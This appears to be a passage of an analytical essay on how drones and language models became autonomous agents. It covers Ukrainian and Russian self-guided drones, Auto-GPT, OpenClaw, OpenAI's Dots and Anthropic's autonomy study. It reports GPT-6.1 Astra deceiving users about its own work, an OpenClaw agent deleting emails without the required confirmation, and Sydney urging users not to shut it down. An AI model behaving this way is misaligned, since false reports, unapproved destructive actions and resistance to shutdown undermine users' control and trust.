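A jammer breaks the link by broadcasting powerful noise on the frequencies the drone uses. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes disable Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings also block the signal, often just as the drone descends towards its target.

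Even a working link can be slow. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report, based on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and makers, gives delays of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at where the truck was, not where it is.

### What the pilot hands over

Terminal guidance solves both problems by moving the last part of the steering onto the drone. CSIS explains how this works with VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems:

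1. The pilot enters a code to unlock the system and flies the drone to the area by radio.
2. If jamming gets too strong on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
3. The pilot searches the video for a target, confirms it and switches on the lock.
4. The software follows the marked object in the camera image and steers towards it.
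5. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly. If it has failed, the drone finishes the attack alone.

A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law runs two programs at once, one to track the target from image to image and one to fly the drone. A neural network also keeps redrawing the target's outline so that the drone stays locked on a moving vehicle.

According to CSIS, this kind of software could once recognise targets from about 300 metres, but now does so from an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. The drone can therefore lock on well before it enters a small jammer's range. At 100 km/h, it would take 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre.

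The pilot still decides where to look, what to attack and when to hand over control. But during those 36 seconds, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack if a soldier surrenders or a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

CSIS reports that this guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. It also calls guided strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed", which fits only if the unguided rate is near 20%. The figures come from people who use or sell the equipment, and the report describes no controlled comparison. A guided drone may also hit a tank without hitting the part that would destroy it. Still, an improvement this large is hard to explain by salesmanship alone, and CSIS reports that one or two guided drones can often do the work of eight or nine unguided ones.

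The Fourth Law's module costs 50 to 100 dollars. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a survey of such weapons, puts the price of a cheap Ukrainian drone at 500 dollars. If 15% of unguided drones succeed, each success costs about 3,300 dollars. If a 100-dollar module raises the success rate to 75%, each success costs 800 dollars. Training also takes less time, since a soldier can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day.

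An army can get almost all of this gain while people still choose the targets. If an army with terminal guidance also let the software choose, its hit rate would not improve another fivefold. It might need fewer pilots, and it could attack where no link works at all, but it would have to accept the software's mistakes about what to attack.

### How many drones carry the software

The most reliable figure dates from 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions. Its industry made nearly 2 million drones that year, so the order was equal to about 0.5% of annual production. This figure leaves out the modules that some units bought separately.

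There is no reliable public figure for the share of Ukraine's FPV drones with guidance in 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* reported that Ukraine's forces expected 3 million FPV drones in 2025. A twentyfold increase on the 2024 order, to 200,000 drones with guidance, would still be under 7% of that supply. The true share could be higher, because makers can add a module to existing models and Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* counted more than 100 Ukrainian companies working on drones with machine vision. A cautious guess for 2026 is between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent.

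Other systems reduce the pilot's role without removing it. During Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia. Planners had chosen the target aircraft in advance, and Ukraine's security service says software took over when drones lost contact with their pilots. Ukraine also uses small swarms in which one person sets the target and the drones coordinate the attack. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal account, describes a mission in which three drones jointly determined when to strike a Russian position.

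Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* quotes Fedorov on a system that launches a drone and guides it into a Shahed, the long-range attack drone Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. The operator selects the Shahed and authorises the attack. The 95% figure can be misleading because the operator's part may be only 5% of the work, but it includes the decision that the 2012 test was about.

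### Weapons said to find their own targets

Some makers and officials describe drones that search an area, pick a target and attack it without a human decision. These claims need careful reading because CSIS found that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for any drone without a crew on board. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi using only ground robots and FPV drones, all of which people steered remotely.

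In October 2023, the maker of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, told New Scientist that the drone had carried out attacks without human control on a small scale. This was the earliest such claim from the war in Ukraine. No video or independent witness has confirmed such an attack, and the company had a commercial interest in making the claim.

In 2025, after examining wreckage of Russia's V2U drone, Ukrainian military intelligence said it could search for and select targets itself. The wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer of a kind that can recognise objects in video, which makes the claim more credible than the similar one about the Saker Scout. But such a computer can also track a target that a pilot has marked, so the hardware alone doesn't show whether the drone chose its own target on a given flight.

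New Scientist published a more specific account in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described a test in which Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, around mid-2024. The drones were instructed to destroy anything in a given area, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

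Nobody saw the attacks, and *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that there was apparently no video from the drones. Pilots sent other drones afterwards to look at the area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes the tally as "a couple of soldiers, one truck." Something else could have killed the soldiers, since the front was full of artillery and piloted drones.

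If Kokhanovskyy is right, this test is almost exactly what the commenter had in mind in 2012, since no person had picked out the soldiers or the truck. But he is only one witness, and he was speaking two years later at a press event for his industry. Company representatives at the same event said that the government bans AI in the last stage of an interception. Taken literally, that would also ban ordinary terminal guidance, so they may have meant only that software may not choose the target. The test does not seem to have led to regular use.

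The best physical evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software was meant to pick the exact target, probably a propane tank, by recognising objects it had learned from images.

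Investigators had several reasons to believe this. The drones had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them by radio. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal attack was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they could read its stored terrain images and the code listing its targets. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the published photographs do not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

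Bondar had been sceptical of such claims. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that when her CSIS report came out, she said killer robots were not yet on the battlefield. In 2026 she told Kramer that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians, and called the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with such AI.

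The software had less to decide at the petrol station than near Chasiv Yar because a person chose the station. A missile aimed at the station's coordinates could have killed the same people, and the drone hit a wall before it reached a tank. The case is therefore good evidence that Russia is letting software choose targets in real attacks, but weaker evidence that the software's choice determined who died.

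| Claim | Main source | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout attacks, 2023 | The maker | The company's statement | Weak |
| V2U chooses its targets, 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence | Wreckage with a suitable computer | Fair for the capability, weak for any particular death |
| "Terminator" test, about 2024 | A drone maker | Piloted drones saw dead soldiers and a truck afterwards | Weak to fair |
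| Molniya attack, July 2026 | Ukrainian officials and investigators | Missing antennas, readable code, computers that reporters saw in similar drones | Strong for the capability, fair for the cause of the deaths |

Ukraine has run its own trials since the "Terminator" test. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Fedorov describes a drone that chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not begun mass production. Nobody had reported deaths from those strikes by late August.

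### The attacks on Kyiv in late 2026

Russia's long-range drones became harder to jam during the autumn. In October, Murdoch (2026) reported in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, could navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Such a drone doesn't need satellite signals, which Ukraine had learned to jam.

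On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that guide themselves. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* explains that two zones of jamming over the city stop drones that rely on satellite or radio signals, but not self-guided ones. In *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, Stanovych (2026) reports that the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said drones that defenders throw off course now attack wherever they end up. The software might look for a new target, or the drone might only dive where it is.

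A drone that navigates without satellites doesn't necessarily choose its own target, since a person can pick the destination before launch. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in the weekly newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that in some designs the software can also search for, choose and attack a target without an operator. Such software can run on a hobbyist's computer that costs about $100. She also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. He thinks Russia uses the attacks to tune its guidance software, partly by studying videos of the damage that residents post.

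If Luzghin is right, Russia is letting the software act in order to find out how well it works, and the errors are harming people in Kyiv. Karnofsky expected operators to wait until they were confident in the software before letting it act.

### A cable that keeps the pilot

A pilot can also beat jamming with a fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds a spool of thin glass fibre as it flies, and video and commands travel through the fibre instead of through the air. There is no radio signal to jam, so the pilot can see and steer until impact.

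This method spread quickly. Fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych 2026, *20% to 70%*). Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* reports that the defence ministry delivered nearly as many in less than four months as in the whole previous year, despite sharp swings in the price of parts.

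In the National Guard, then, at most 30% of drones depended on radio or flew without any link. Other forces may have a different mix, but the use of cables seriously weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to adopt autonomy. Cables and onboard computers can both keep a drone working despite jamming, and this large force mostly chose cables, which keep a person in control throughout the flight.

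The cable also adds weight and can snag or break, and the pilot still has to work within its length. This leaves Ukrainian pilots exposed to Rubicon, a Russian unit that hunts them. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, a July 2025 interview, Fedorov said that Ukraine wanted to respond to these attacks first by letting pilots work from any city in the country, and eventually by making the drones autonomous. In the first step, a pilot hundreds of kilometres away would be much safer but would still choose the target.

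Armies have wanted autonomy mostly because radio links fail, pilots die and soldiers are scarce. Amdahl's law, on which the 2012 comment relied, has little to do with this, although the delay in the radio link gives software an advantage against moving vehicles.

### Why commanders still want a person to choose

Recognising a target is harder than following one that somebody has marked. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, including Russian tanks in a field. The developers had trained the software on footage of such tanks.

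A program trained mostly on summer footage can make errors in snow. Russia has put tyres and different paint on its aircraft so that they no longer match the images stored in a drone's memory. Targets only a few pixels wide are also hard to identify. Better cameras would help, but they are expensive for a weapon that flies once.

The article's headline is too strong after Zaporizhzhia, but its account of ordinary practice still seems right. One of the developers said both sides could already build fully autonomous weapons but did not use them widely. He expected adoption to increase over the next 18 months. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a September 2026 report on drones and missiles by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

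Some of the people interviewed also feared that misidentification would kill their own soldiers. Ukrainian and Russian troops use many of the same vehicles, and their positions can be close together. A commander told New Scientist that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the crucial decisions, and mentioned Ukraine's commitment to international humanitarian law.

The break-even rule helps explain where armies have tried full autonomy. A false identification beside friendly trenches may kill the commander's own men, so a pilot's judgement is worth a lot. In an area with only enemy soldiers, the same mistake may waste a 500-dollar drone. When Russia tests a drone on a Ukrainian city, most of the harm from an error falls on civilians whom its army is already bombing. Russia therefore has little reason to pay for a reviewer, although the harm is greater than in the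 other two cases.

The rule doesn't explain everything, since both armies must consider law and public opinion as well as their losses. But it suggests that better recognition software would weaken the main practical reason for keeping the pilot. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, expects its next version to match the best pilots. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, but the trend on easier tasks supports it, since a lock-on range of 1 km was unusual only a few years ago.

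### Delivery and police drones

Civil drones have become more autonomous than military ones, partly because their errors are easier to count and nobody is jamming them. A delivery drone from Wing, a sister company of Google, flies its route and lowers the package without anyone steering. One person watches several drones at once and can intervene, an arrangement known as "human on the loop".

Under the ordinary American rules for small drones, a pilot must keep the aircraft in sight and may fly only one at a time. Delivery companies and police forces can get permission to exceed these limits, but must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how they will avoid collisions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights out of sight, under which a company would be responsible for a highly automated fleet and its staff would oversee the flights without steering each one. The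 FAA would approve the system once instead of requiring a pilot for every flight.

Police in several American cities send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. The drone may take off from a roof and fly to the address automatically, but an officer watches the video and decides what to do, so the drone remains a tool in policing.

Bill Edwards, a retired soldier who trains people to defend against drones, expects this to change. In Small Wars Journal's *Disciplined Autonomy* (2026), he predicts that by 2035 one person will oversee dozens or hundreds of drones and intervene only when something unusual happens. He wants organisations to extend a system's authority in stages, after testing each one, much as Karnofsky suggested for software in 2012. Edwards also warns that organisations tend to rush the stage at which the machine starts making decisions, and that rare but serious failures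 can go unnoticed in a system that "usually works".

### The 2012 test in December 2026

Drones already met the weak condition in 2022, since they could do alone what once needed a pilot. They can now also complete attacks despite jamming, intercept other drones and cross a country without satellite signals.

The strong condition is probably met too. On the stricter reading, it requires drones to decide for themselves what to attack and to kill people as a result. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the Chasiv Yar test met it in full. The Zaporizhzhia case meets it only in part, but the evidence is better. Neither case is conclusive, but it would be surprising if both accounts were wrong and all the Russian and Ukrainian trials since then had killed nobody. Both cases came after the commenter's ten years were up, so the prediction probably came true late.

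This should change few minds about tools in general, because a major war between two armies with capable engineers made a yes likely whether or not the conversion view is true. For example, someone might give the conversion view a 50% chance and think that a yes by 2026 was 98% likely if the view is true and 90% likely if it is false. The yes would then raise their belief to only 52%.

Many operators have converted their drones to fly the final approach autonomously, and the number is growing. Conversion to autonomous target selection has been shown only in trials and a small number of attacks, even though both armies badly need more soldiers and a suitable computer costs about as much as a cheap phone. The existence claim, that some operators will convert, therefore holds for these weapons, but the majority claim does not yet hold for target selection, the decision that matters most. The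 compulsion claim is also in doubt, because units that switched to cable-controlled drones kept their pilots and stayed in the fight. Four years of war may be too short to settle that claim, however, and a breakthrough in target recognition by one side would put much more pressure on the other to convert.

Makers and soldiers led most of these changes. Ukrainian companies developed terminal guidance to meet front-line units' needs, largely without a formal plan. The defence ministry then set standards for the modules and bought them in quantity. A pilot completes the conversion on each flight by flipping the switch. Fedorov's ministry backed the interceptor system and oversaw the Crimean trials, while the "Terminator" test seems to have come from a maker and a unit willing to try its drones. It is not publicly known who ordered the Molniya attacks, but whoever prepared the drones ruled out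 pilot control before launch by sending them without antennas.

None of these machines became a general agent. The same FPV frame can serve as a bomb, a bomber, a scout or a radio relay, but only because soldiers swap its parts. The Fourth Law plans to add automatic bomb release, target recognition, navigation without satellites, and take-off and landing. A pilot would then only have to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. The drone would do more of the mission alone, but the mission would still be to fly somewhere and attack something.

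Cost also keeps the software narrow. Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small sets of images, because these models run on cheap chips and can be updated quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. A more capable model would need a heavier computer and more power, which would leave less room for explosives and fuel. When the owner expects to lose a drone on its first flight, any ability that flight doesn't require adds weight without benefit.

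## How users and companies turned language models into agents

Unlike drones, language models could handle many kinds of tasks before they could act. GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside programmers in June 2020, could write about almost any subject but could only produce text. Anyone who gave it a way to act would have a wide-ranging agent from the start. Language models are therefore a more direct test of the generality claim than drones.

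People tried this almost immediately. Gwern later recalled that within a few weeks somebody had connected GPT-3 to a command line, the text window where programmers type instructions to a computer, and tried to make it run by itself. A command is only a line of text, so connecting the two took little work. Nothing very useful seems to have come of it.

### Two home-made agents

The idea became popular in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small software company in Edinburgh, published a free program called Auto-GPT. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes a second program, created at about the same time by Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle. Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" that suggested business ideas and drafted plans, and he wondered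 whether GPT-4 could run the whole company.

Nakajima modelled the program on his own working day. He told Fast Company Middle East that he starts with the first task on his list, adds new ones as he goes and reorders the list at night. A friend named the program BabyAGI. The original version only wrote out its answers, so it was still a tool. By mid-April several other developers had published versions that acted on the internet.

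Both programs put something very like Tallinn's main loop around GPT-4. Some people used BabyAGI to look for customers, and one cycle of a version that could act would have gone roughly like this:

1. The user typed a goal, such as finding companies that might buy a certain product.
2. The program asked GPT-4 for a list of tasks, perhaps beginning with a web search for firms of the right size.
3. The program sent GPT-4 the first task, together with the goal and any stored results that seemed relevant.
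4. GPT-4 replied with an action, such as a search query, and the program carried it out.
5. The program stored the result in a database.
6. The program asked GPT-4 to add new tasks in light of the result and reorder the list, then went back to step 3 with whatever task was now at the top.

Auto-GPT also had the model explain each choice. When Corin (2023) gave it goals about investing money, the model first wrote that it needed to know the state of the financial market and would search Google. Auto-GPT normally asked its user to approve each command, but users could turn it into a more autonomous agent by switching on "continuous mode", which let it run without asking.

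According to Know Your Meme, Auto-GPT topped the trending list on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 3 April. By 12 April more than 33,000 people had given it a star, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or about 2,500 a day. Interest later faded. Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* shows 188,200 stars in late November 2026, but only 826 of those came in the previous 61 days, or about 14 a day.

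### Why long tasks failed

The demonstrations were impressive, but people had picked the best ones. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, observed that the agents were better at planning than at acting reliably. An agent builds each step on the one before, so an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, whereas a user who asks a chatbot one question can ignore a bad answer.

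If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the task correctly is pⁿ. With 20 steps and a 95% success rate per step, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

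The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the agent or a person watching it notices and corrects half the errors, a 95% success rate per step becomes 97.5%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. Early agents often repeated their errors instead of correcting them. Auto-GPT could lose track of what it had done and attempt the same subtask repeatedly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed this on the limited amount of text that GPT-4 could take in at once.

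Failure also cost money, because OpenAI charged for each call to the model and a program stuck in a loop kept making them. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that large accidental bills were the most immediate risk.

By the break-even rule, most of these users should have kept approving each step or done the work themselves. Some ran the agents anyway, probably out of curiosity. That fits poorly with Karnofsky's expectation that people let software act only once they are very confident in it, although being wrong usually cost these users only money.

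The table also shows how much success depended on the model. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of finishing a 20-step task and makes finishing a 100-step task about 60 times more likely. Few of the users who could write a better loop could also train a better model.

### The makers train models to act

Companies had begun working on agents before Auto-GPT appeared. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and quote what it found. By the time Kahn wrote, the start-up Adept had raised $415 million to build commercial AI assistants. In June 2023 OpenAI released versions of its models trained to recognise when a request needed an outside program and to write the call in a form the program could read.

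Later training covered whole tasks. A developer gives the model a practice environment, such as a folder of code containing a bug, and lets it try to fix the bug many times. An automatic test checks each attempt, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that pass. The model practises both choosing commands and responding when one fails. This helps with the compounding problem, because the model makes fewer errors and recovers from more of them.

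In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could fill in web forms and place orders, according to VentureBeat. A separate product, Deep Research, wrote long reports from online sources. The Decoder reports that neither could do the other's job, and that OpenAI merged them into ChatGPT agent that July. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the example of a user asking the agent to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. The agent worked on its own virtual computer and asked for permission before taking any action with consequences.

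OpenAI therefore sold both the adviser and the agent, and it decided when the agent had to ask for permission. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that users still had to start every task, and that future agents should do things without being asked.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, a model improved at using computers and at long, complex work (OpenAI, 2026). On 29 September it launched Dots, agents that run on this model. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and is always on, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared using one to delegating work to an engineer or a chief of staff.

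The journalist Casey Newton tried Dots, OpenAI's paid AI agent for work, before its launch. It handled a far wider range of tasks than any drone or lift can. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), it turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped complete an insurance form by finding his lease, searching city websites and checking his budget.

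Makers also have their own reasons to want agents. Meta offers its agent Muse for free and plans to take a cut of transactions. Under that plan, Meta gains when Muse completes a purchase, even if the user would have been better off reading three suggestions first. The break-even rule doesn't cover such a maker, because it may neither pay for a review nor bear the loss from an error.

The day before it launched the agents, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. This fault is especially serious in an agent, because users who no longer watch it work depend on its report. The decision supports Karnofsky's view that developers show some care, but OpenAI still launched the agents, using an older model that it considered much better aligned.

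### OpenClaw

The clearest recent case of users turning language models into agents began outside the large companies. In November 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released a free personal agent that was renamed several times before becoming OpenClaw. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Neurohive describes it as a wrapper that can connect to almost any language model, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. The user supplies the model and chooses which accounts and files the agent can access.

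OpenClaw can start working without a message from the user, because at regular intervals it sends the model a "heartbeat", a request to check whether anything needs doing. One user was paying for 48 heartbeats a day, one every half hour. This is Tallinn's loop running on a home computer, with the user's email and calendar as the state of the world.

OpenClaw spread faster than Auto-GPT had. *Agents Unleashed* reports that it drew 2 million visitors within a few days of becoming popular in late January 2026, and that Apple's Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought them to run agents around the clock. OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub by 2 March and more than 370,000 by August. The United Nations University attributes this growth to easier access, since setting up earlier agents took programming knowledge, while anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw.

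The best evidence of what users did with OpenClaw comes from Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from between 31 January and 26 April 2026. A language model picked out first-person accounts and labelled each one with what mattered to the writer, which part of the agent this concerned and whether the writer got what they wanted. That left 73,093 posts. Human coders checked the labels on a sample of 400.

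Ma and colleagues found that many users kept giving the agent access to more things. One user, who could not write code, wanted it to open programs and search the web by itself. Another was arranging to give it a phone number and a funded debit card. In posts about what the agent could do on its own, 77% of writers got what they wanted, compared with 47% in posts about whether it was dependable. Judging from their figures, less than 3% of all posts were mainly about approving or interrupting the agent's actions.

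The examples of wider access come from a close reading of 240 excerpts, so they don't show what most users did. People who post often also count more than once, and satisfied users may never post. Even so, the study gives a much better picture of ordinary use than star counts do.

It also contains some evidence against Gwern's argument. After repeated failures, users usually kept OpenClaw but expected less of it or switched to another model. One user who had helped others fix their agents observed that the agents that lasted belonged to people who could explain in one sentence what their agent did. These people had a general agent and got the most from it by giving it a narrow job.

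### When the approval step disappears

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, instructed OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her emails. The agent had followed this instruction when she tried it on a small "toy" inbox, but on her real inbox it began deleting emails without confirming. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

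The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* gives the cause as "context compaction". A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so when the record of a task grows too long, the program replaces the older part with a summary. Yue's large inbox filled the record, and the summary left out her instruction to ask first. The agent then continued as if she had never given it.

Nobody had decided to turn the tool into an agent. Yue's requirement was a sentence in the text the model was reading, so it could disappear, while a lock built into the email program would have stayed in place. Tallinn had warned in 2011 that a bug could turn a predictor into an agent, and this was a small example. It also raises a problem for Karnofsky's idea of dropping human review of a step once it has clearly worked, because Yue did run a trial, but it was too small to show the fault.

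Other users lost control of their agents in more ordinary ways. A computer science student told his agent to explore what it could do, and later found that it had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches. ThaiCERT warned in *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) of more than 230 harmful add-ons that appeared between 27 January and 1 February. Many posed as trading or social media tools, and their instructions tricked people into installing malware.

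Steinberger designed OpenClaw for private use on one person's machine, but that limit depended on operators respecting it. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, cites checks in late March that found about 500,000 copies reachable from the open internet, at least 15,000 of which an attacker could directly take over. Some owners had misconfigured the agent, and others had exposed it on purpose.

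Large companies soon took an interest. Fortune (2026) reported that on 15 February Altman announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI to work on personal agents, and that OpenClaw would continue as an open project under a foundation. Steinberger wrote in a post, quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, which would need more thought about safety and "access to the very latest models and research". That month Microsoft's chief executive compared OpenClaw to a virus because of its security risk, but by May the company was testing its own product based on OpenClaw.

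### Who did the converting

| Case | Who gave the model the power to act | Who decided what needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on a command line, 2020 | Users | Users |
| BabyAGI, 2023 | Other developers, working from Nakajima's code | Whoever ran it |
| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Steinberger and the users who connected their accounts | Users, until the instruction got lost |

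Operators behaved much as Gwern expected. Each time a more capable model appeared, some of them let it act, often before it could do this well. This settles the existence claim for language models of this strength. It is much weaker evidence for the majority claim, because starring a project on GitHub takes almost no effort and hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots that only answered them.

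But willing operators were not enough. Auto-GPT already had a goal, a set of commands, a memory and a setting for running unattended. OpenClaw is easier to use and can start work without a prompt, but its basic loop is similar. The larger difference is probably the model, which developers had by then trained to use tools and keep working through long tasks. Nobody seems to have run the same loop on a 2023 model and a 2026 model, so how much of the improvement came from the model is a matter of judgement.

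OpenAI had trained a model to browse the web more than a year before Auto-GPT, and investors had already put hundreds of millions of dollars into agents, so makers did not need hobbyists to give them the idea. Users did show how strong the demand was and what people would tolerate, and OpenAI hired one of the programmers who had shown this. With language models, the maker was often at least as eager for agents as the operator, unlike in the old argument, where a careful maker supplies a tool and an impatient operator turns it into an agent.

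The generality claim fits language-model agents much better than it fit drones. Dots and OpenClaw can pursue many kinds of goals across many kinds of computer work, so they are general agents in the ordinary sense, though they aren't good at everything. People built broad advisers first and then let them act, rather than gradually giving narrow machines more jobs.

### The 2023 debate and Kokotajlo's forecast

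In April 2023, while Auto-GPT was still gaining stars on GitHub, someone asked on a forum whether Karnofsky or his critics had been right about tools and agents. One commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the new chatbots so early, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could.

Another commenter judged both sides "fairly wrong" because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected, yet was extremely unagentic. This surprised the commenter, who had assumed that a system would need agency to become so capable. Others disagreed about how unagentic the models were. One pointed out that they had learned to predict people, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. The reply was that GPT-4 could pass a law school entrance test, but researchers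 had to coax it through things that even a modest agent should do unprompted.

As the surprised commenter noticed, GPT-4 had become very capable without taking many actions, which counted against Gwern's claim about intelligence. Gwern's economic argument held up better, because developers were keen to add the agency that GPT-4 lacked.

Daniel Kokotajlo took the firmest position in the thread. He thought AI development was heading by default towards the kind of agents the Singularity Institute had worried about, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He said he would be proved "very wrong" if the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete five years later, in April 2028, and coordination to slow down agents had played no part in this. Such systems would be unable to take long series of actions with humans out of the loop or to learn while in use.

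With sixteen months to go, the sceptical outcome is already almost impossible. Agents like OpenClaw and Dots carry out long series of actions while their users do something else. There is less evidence that agents learn while in use. Most keep notes and look them up later, but the model stays the same until its maker trains it again. Neurohive mentions a project called OpenClaw-RL that trains a model during conversations, though it seems to be an experiment. The weaker evidence on learning doesn't make the sceptical outcome plausible, because that outcome requires all of Kokotajlo's conditions to hold.

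Kokotajlo's forecast was right. Karnofsky and his critics disagreed about whether capable AI would remain a tool by default, and the evidence since 2023 supports the critics. But the forecast was fairly safe. Even the commenter who called both sides wrong expected agents to arrive eventually, so their arrival is little help in deciding between that commenter's view and Kokotajlo's.

His broader claim is harder to judge. The Singularity Institute worried about systems that pursue goals against their owners' wishes, but an agent can act without approval and have no such goals. For example, Yue's agent deleted her emails because a summary had omitted her instruction. GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports about its own work are closer to what the institute feared, but a model might learn to make such reports simply because its training rewarded work that looked finished.

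## How much independence people give AI agents in daily use

By early 2026, people could turn some AI tools into agents by changing one setting. Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code on its user's computer, normally needed the user's approval before it changed a file or ran a command. Switching on auto-approve let it proceed without that approval. The largest set of figures on how people used the setting comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and the models behind it.

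### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions, which it divided into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. For agents that other companies built on Claude, Anthropic could see only individual actions, so it sampled about a million of them and had Claude estimate how risky each was and whether a person was involved.

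Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

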